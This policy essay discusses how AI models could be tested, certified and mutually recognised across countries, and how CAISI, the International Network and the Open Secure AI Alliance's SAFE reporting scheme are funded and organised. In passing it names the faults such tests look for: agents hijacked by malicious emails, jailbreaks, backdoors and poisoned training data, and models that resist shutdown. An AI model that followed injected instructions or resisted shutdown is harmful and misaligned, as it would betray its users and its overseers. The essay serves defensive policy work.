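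These auditors would mostly examine a developer's risk management, including whether its safeguards are adequate given the model's benefits and dangers. The draft defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. Catastrophic risk is a sensible focus for the most powerful models, but a bank would learn little from such an audit about whether an agent will follow instructions in a malicious email. The audit also needs the developer's cooperation, whereas a laboratory can test Kimi K3's published weights even if Moonshot objects.

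An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how to keep private testers honest. Factories there had hired and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Esther Duflo and other economists worked with the regulator to change this for a random group of factories. Auditors were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund, and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. They became about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory had complied, and the factories polluted less.

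Model testing could work the same way. Developers would pay into a common fund, the accrediting body would pick the laboratory, and a second laboratory would repeat a random sample of tests. Repeating a test on a model should be easier than remeasuring a chimney's emissions, because the model file doesn't change between tests.

### How countries accept one another's certificates

If every country tested every model separately, developers would pay for the same work many times. Countries can avoid this through mutual recognition, which means accepting one another's test certificates. The longest-running example in computer security is the Common Criteria, a standard that the United States, Canada and four European countries created in the 1990s by merging their existing standards.

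A developer that wants a certificate writes a document setting out what its product protects and against which threats. A licensed laboratory tests those claims, and a national body reviews the work and issues the certificate. The other members of the arrangement accept it without repeating the tests. About 30 countries belong, and roughly half of them issue certificates. Experts from other members periodically inspect each issuing body. A member can still refuse to accept another member's certificate on national security grounds.

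The standard has seven assurance levels. At level 2, examiners review design documents, repeat some of the developer's tests and try fairly basic attacks. From level 4 they also inspect source code, and they must try increasingly skilled attacks at the higher levels. Members used to recognise certificates up to level 4. In 2014 they lowered the general limit to level 2, and kept level 4 only for product types for which experts from several countries had jointly written detailed requirements.

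They capped recognition because thorough examinations depend on the examiner's skill, so two laboratories can reach different conclusions about the same product. Governments are also reluctant to rely on foreign examiners for their most sensitive systems. A group of European countries accepts one another's higher-level certificates for smart cards, but their laboratories have spent years agreeing on how to attack the chips when testing them.

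AI tests would probably divide in the same way. Countries could readily accept one another's results from file scans and fixed sets of hijacking attacks, which are much the same wherever the tests are run, but they would want to repeat searches for backdoors and tests of weapons knowledge. Mutual recognition would save developers a lot of routine work, but governments would still duplicate the hardest part of the testing.

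A certificate can also mislead people who don't read its terms. Windows 2000 earned a level 4 certificate in 2002, but the requirements behind it were written for systems whose users weren't hostile. The following year the Blaster worm spread through Windows 2000 computers around the world.

China has adopted the text of the standard but doesn't belong to the recognition arrangement. Chinese companies can still get certificates through other countries, as Huawei has from European bodies. But members don't have to accept a certificate issued in Beijing, and a European certificate doesn't exempt a product from China's own rules. A company that sells in both markets may have to get its products tested twice.

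This gap would matter more for open-weight models because many of the popular ones are Chinese. Western laboratories could test Qwen as easily as they test Huawei's products, so buyers would still get information about it. But Chinese developers would have no say in the tests that determined their reputation abroad, and Chinese laboratories that found a flaw in an American model would have no recognised way to report it.

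### The International Network and a neutral tester

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the nearest thing to a Common Criteria for AI. The United States and nine other governments use it to share evaluation methods, according to Just Security. It began in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. Its first joint exercise tested Meta's Llama 3.1 and examined how small differences in method changed the results, which countries need to understand before they can rely on one another's scores. The network doesn't issue certificates or require members to accept one another's findings.

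*Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes that close partners within the network turn this shared work into standing joint assessments, like the one CAISI and UK AISI made of Kimi K3. India, Israel, the Netherlands, Poland and Taiwan could contribute from outside the network. The article argues that Beijing would then find it harder to dismiss restrictions as American protectionism. That's probably right, though the partners would have to show that they test everyone's models. Until 2026, UK AISI's published work covered only American systems, so it gave readers little information about the Chinese models many of them were downloading.

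*Regulate, Don't Ban* goes further and proposes that a neutral international agency do the testing, with all governments deferring to its assessments. It suggests inviting China to help build the agency and write standards for both countries' models.

| | International Network | Neutral agency |
|---|---|---|
| Members | The United States and nine other governments | Potentially every country, including China |
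| Main work | Sharing and comparing methods | Testing models and issuing findings |
| Effect of a result | Each government decides for itself | Governments would defer to it |
| Status | Operating | Proposal |

A neutral agency would solve the problem of China's absence from the Common Criteria, but governments that reserve the right to reject a certificate for a firewall are unlikely to defer to the agency on a model that can break into one. Some tests would also be dangerous to share, because a good test of hacking ability includes working attacks on real software. The United States and China would each worry that the other's spies might use those attacks.

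The agency would have a better chance if it started with dangers that China and the United States share. Chinese and American banks both want agents that ignore malicious emails, and neither government wants a model that resists being shut down. Tests for those faults could be public, while each country could keep its weapons-related tests private.

### CAISI's budget

CAISI couldn't run even a modest version of these schemes on its current budget. Congress provided it with up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Proposed funding for later years varies widely.

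| Proposal | Amount a year |
|---|---|
| House Science Committee's bill, 2027 to 2032 | $20 million |
| Administration's request for 2027 | $28 million |
| *Test, Standardize, Restrict* | $60 million |
| Obernolte's amendment to the House bill, withdrawn | $100 million |

The House bill would only authorise the money, and Congress would still have to appropriate it. Obernolte called his own bill's $20 million "insufficient" but conceded that nobody yet knew the right figure. He also proposed lifting the bill's cap on how many technical experts CAISI could hire, then withdrew that proposal too. The cap could matter as much as the budget, because skilled people do the parts of testing that computers can't.

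Sixty million dollars is six times what CAISI received in 2026 but only about 5% of the $1.1 billion that the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would provide for NIST. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) notes that NIST had $55 million for AI research and measurement in 2026, including CAISI's $10 million. Congress could therefore find the money if it treats testing as a priority.

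The administration's request raises a different problem, because it would expand CAISI partly for commercial reasons. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) lists the analysis of leading Chinese models among CAISI's tasks, but gives the expansion's purpose as speeding up "America's technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". CAISI can still measure a model accurately, but foreign buyers will reasonably want someone else to check, which is a good reason to fund outside laboratories as well. The same request would cut funding for NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, even though NIST also runs the programme that accredits private testing laboratories.

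### Equal treatment, appeals and costs

A fair scheme would put every model through the same tests and report the developer's country separately. A buyer worried about Chinese law could then reject a Chinese model that passed, without testers having to mark it as failed. Testers should also avoid comparing one model's bare weights with another's finished service.

Developers need a way to challenge a bad result. The 2018 procurement act behind the DeepSeek order normally gives a supplier notice and 30 days to respond before an exclusion, and the supplier can go to court afterwards. Only the named supplier has those rights, so someone who built a medical model on a DeepSeek base would have no right to be heard, despite having just as much at stake. When a model's weights are public, an appeal could be fairly simple. The laboratory would hand over its records, a second laboratory would repeat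 the test within a few weeks, and the log would list the result as disputed until then. Derivative developers and independent researchers should be able to start an appeal too.

The cost of vetting could shut out small developers even if the rules didn't. The Defense Department estimates that a small company's outside assessment under its cybersecurity certification programme costs about $105,000 over three years. Someone who fine-tunes a model at home won't pay anything like that. Hubs could run the file scans and automated hijacking tests for free, and public funds could cover expert examinations of important base models. McKernon and colleagues also suggest saving money by letting developers group their models into families and keep full details only for the most capable ones. That works for record-keeping, but a test result for the largest Qwen model is weak evidence of how well a small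 one resists hijacking.

Roll Call reports that in June the House Science Committee approved bills that would have NIST set up a voluntary programme to track flaws in AI systems and a pilot to help developers document their models. Buyers' software could check a public record of flaws between tests.

### What the Open Secure AI Alliance has produced

Industry has begun some of this work without waiting for Congress. Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026 with more than 35 partners, including Microsoft, IBM and Cisco. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among the launch partners (StorageReview, *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members*). Membership passed 120 within weeks. In September the Linux Foundation (2026), which manages many large open-source projects, announced that the Alliance had joined it, so Nvidia no longer runs the group on its own.

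Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes the Open Secure AI Alliance's main joint product, a draft plan for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). SAFE would be a confidential system for reporting AI security incidents and near misses. Staff would look for failures that recur across companies and publish advice, and possibly reusable tests and detection rules. Members would have to disclose certain incidents and keep detailed records, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive adds that they would be expected to notify affected customers within a set time, such as 72 hours. As of early September, SAFE was still the only proposal open for comment in the alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open*.

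SAFE is modeled on NASA's aviation reporting system, which lets pilots report their mistakes in confidence. Pilots use it partly because the aviation regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. A private alliance can't offer companies that protection, so their lawyers may advise them to report as little as possible.

Members have also shared many tools, listed in Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. Nvidia contributed Garak, a program that tests models for data leaks, hijacking and jailbreaks, and a catalogue of scanned and signed instruction sets for agents. Microsoft shared software that turns past incidents into repeatable tests. The coding company Cognition released an evaluation of security and alignment risks in models derived from open-source ones, and reports that further training can reduce those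 risks. This evaluation is especially relevant because government laboratories are least likely to test derived models.

Several of these tools predate the Alliance, which hasn't combined them into a standard test or a shared log of results. Still, a small developer can now run a decent set of security checks for free. If SAFE starts operating, its reports could also show which faults testers keep missing, provided enough detail becomes public for buyers to connect a fault to a particular model.

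### Public money for open models

Governments can also pay for alternatives to Chinese models. In 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to the Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle non-profit, to build fully open models for science. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 to make permanent a pilot programme that gives researchers shared computing power for AI.

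Public funders could require developers to publish their data and code as a condition of funding. Unlike a ban on Chinese models, this would let examiners search the training data for poisoned documents.

The weakness is speed, because the $152 million is spread over several years while companies like Airbnb choose a model for what it can do now. A public model that arrives a year late may be excellent for research but still attract few businesses. Funders could look at how many people build on a model, as well as its benchmark scores, before deciding whether to pay for the next one.

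### Too weak, or too hard to contain

Supporters of mandatory vetting object that voluntary attestations help the companies that need them least. A large bank will set up a policy and check the log, while a start-up in a hurry will download whatever works. The record of voluntary labels partly supports this objection. The White House launched the US Cyber Trust Mark, a security label for household devices, in January 2025. By the end of that year UL Solutions, the company chosen to lead the programme, had withdrawn after the telecoms regulator opened an investigation into its ties to China. Even website certificates were reliably logged in public only after Chrome began rejecting unlogged ones.

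Chrome's rule excluded almost nobody because logging a certificate is free and automatic for website owners. Programs that run models could follow this example by checking the log of model results by default and displaying any warning before loading a file. They shouldn't block models just for lacking results, since most derivatives would never have any. Singapore makes its security labels optional for most household devices and compulsory only for home routers. Finland, Germany and South Korea have agreed to recognise these labels.

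Opponents of any official list reply that a narrow one won't stay narrow. They can point to Section 889 of a 2018 defence law, which covers equipment from Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese companies. Its first part stopped federal agencies from buying the equipment. Its second, in force since August 2020, stops agencies from contracting with any business that uses the equipment as an important part of its systems, even if it does so only in work unrelated to the government. If Congress did the same for AI models, a company with a single federal contract might have to remove Qwen from everything it runs.

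The objection that a list will spread beyond its intended uses has more historical support than the complaint that a voluntary log is too weak. Software can make a log easier to use, but a company that has removed a model to keep a contract has little reason to bring it back. Congress could limit this spread with a law that restricts a list for defence and critical infrastructure to named systems, forbids agencies to ask contractors about models they use elsewhere, and ends the list after three years unless Congress renews it.
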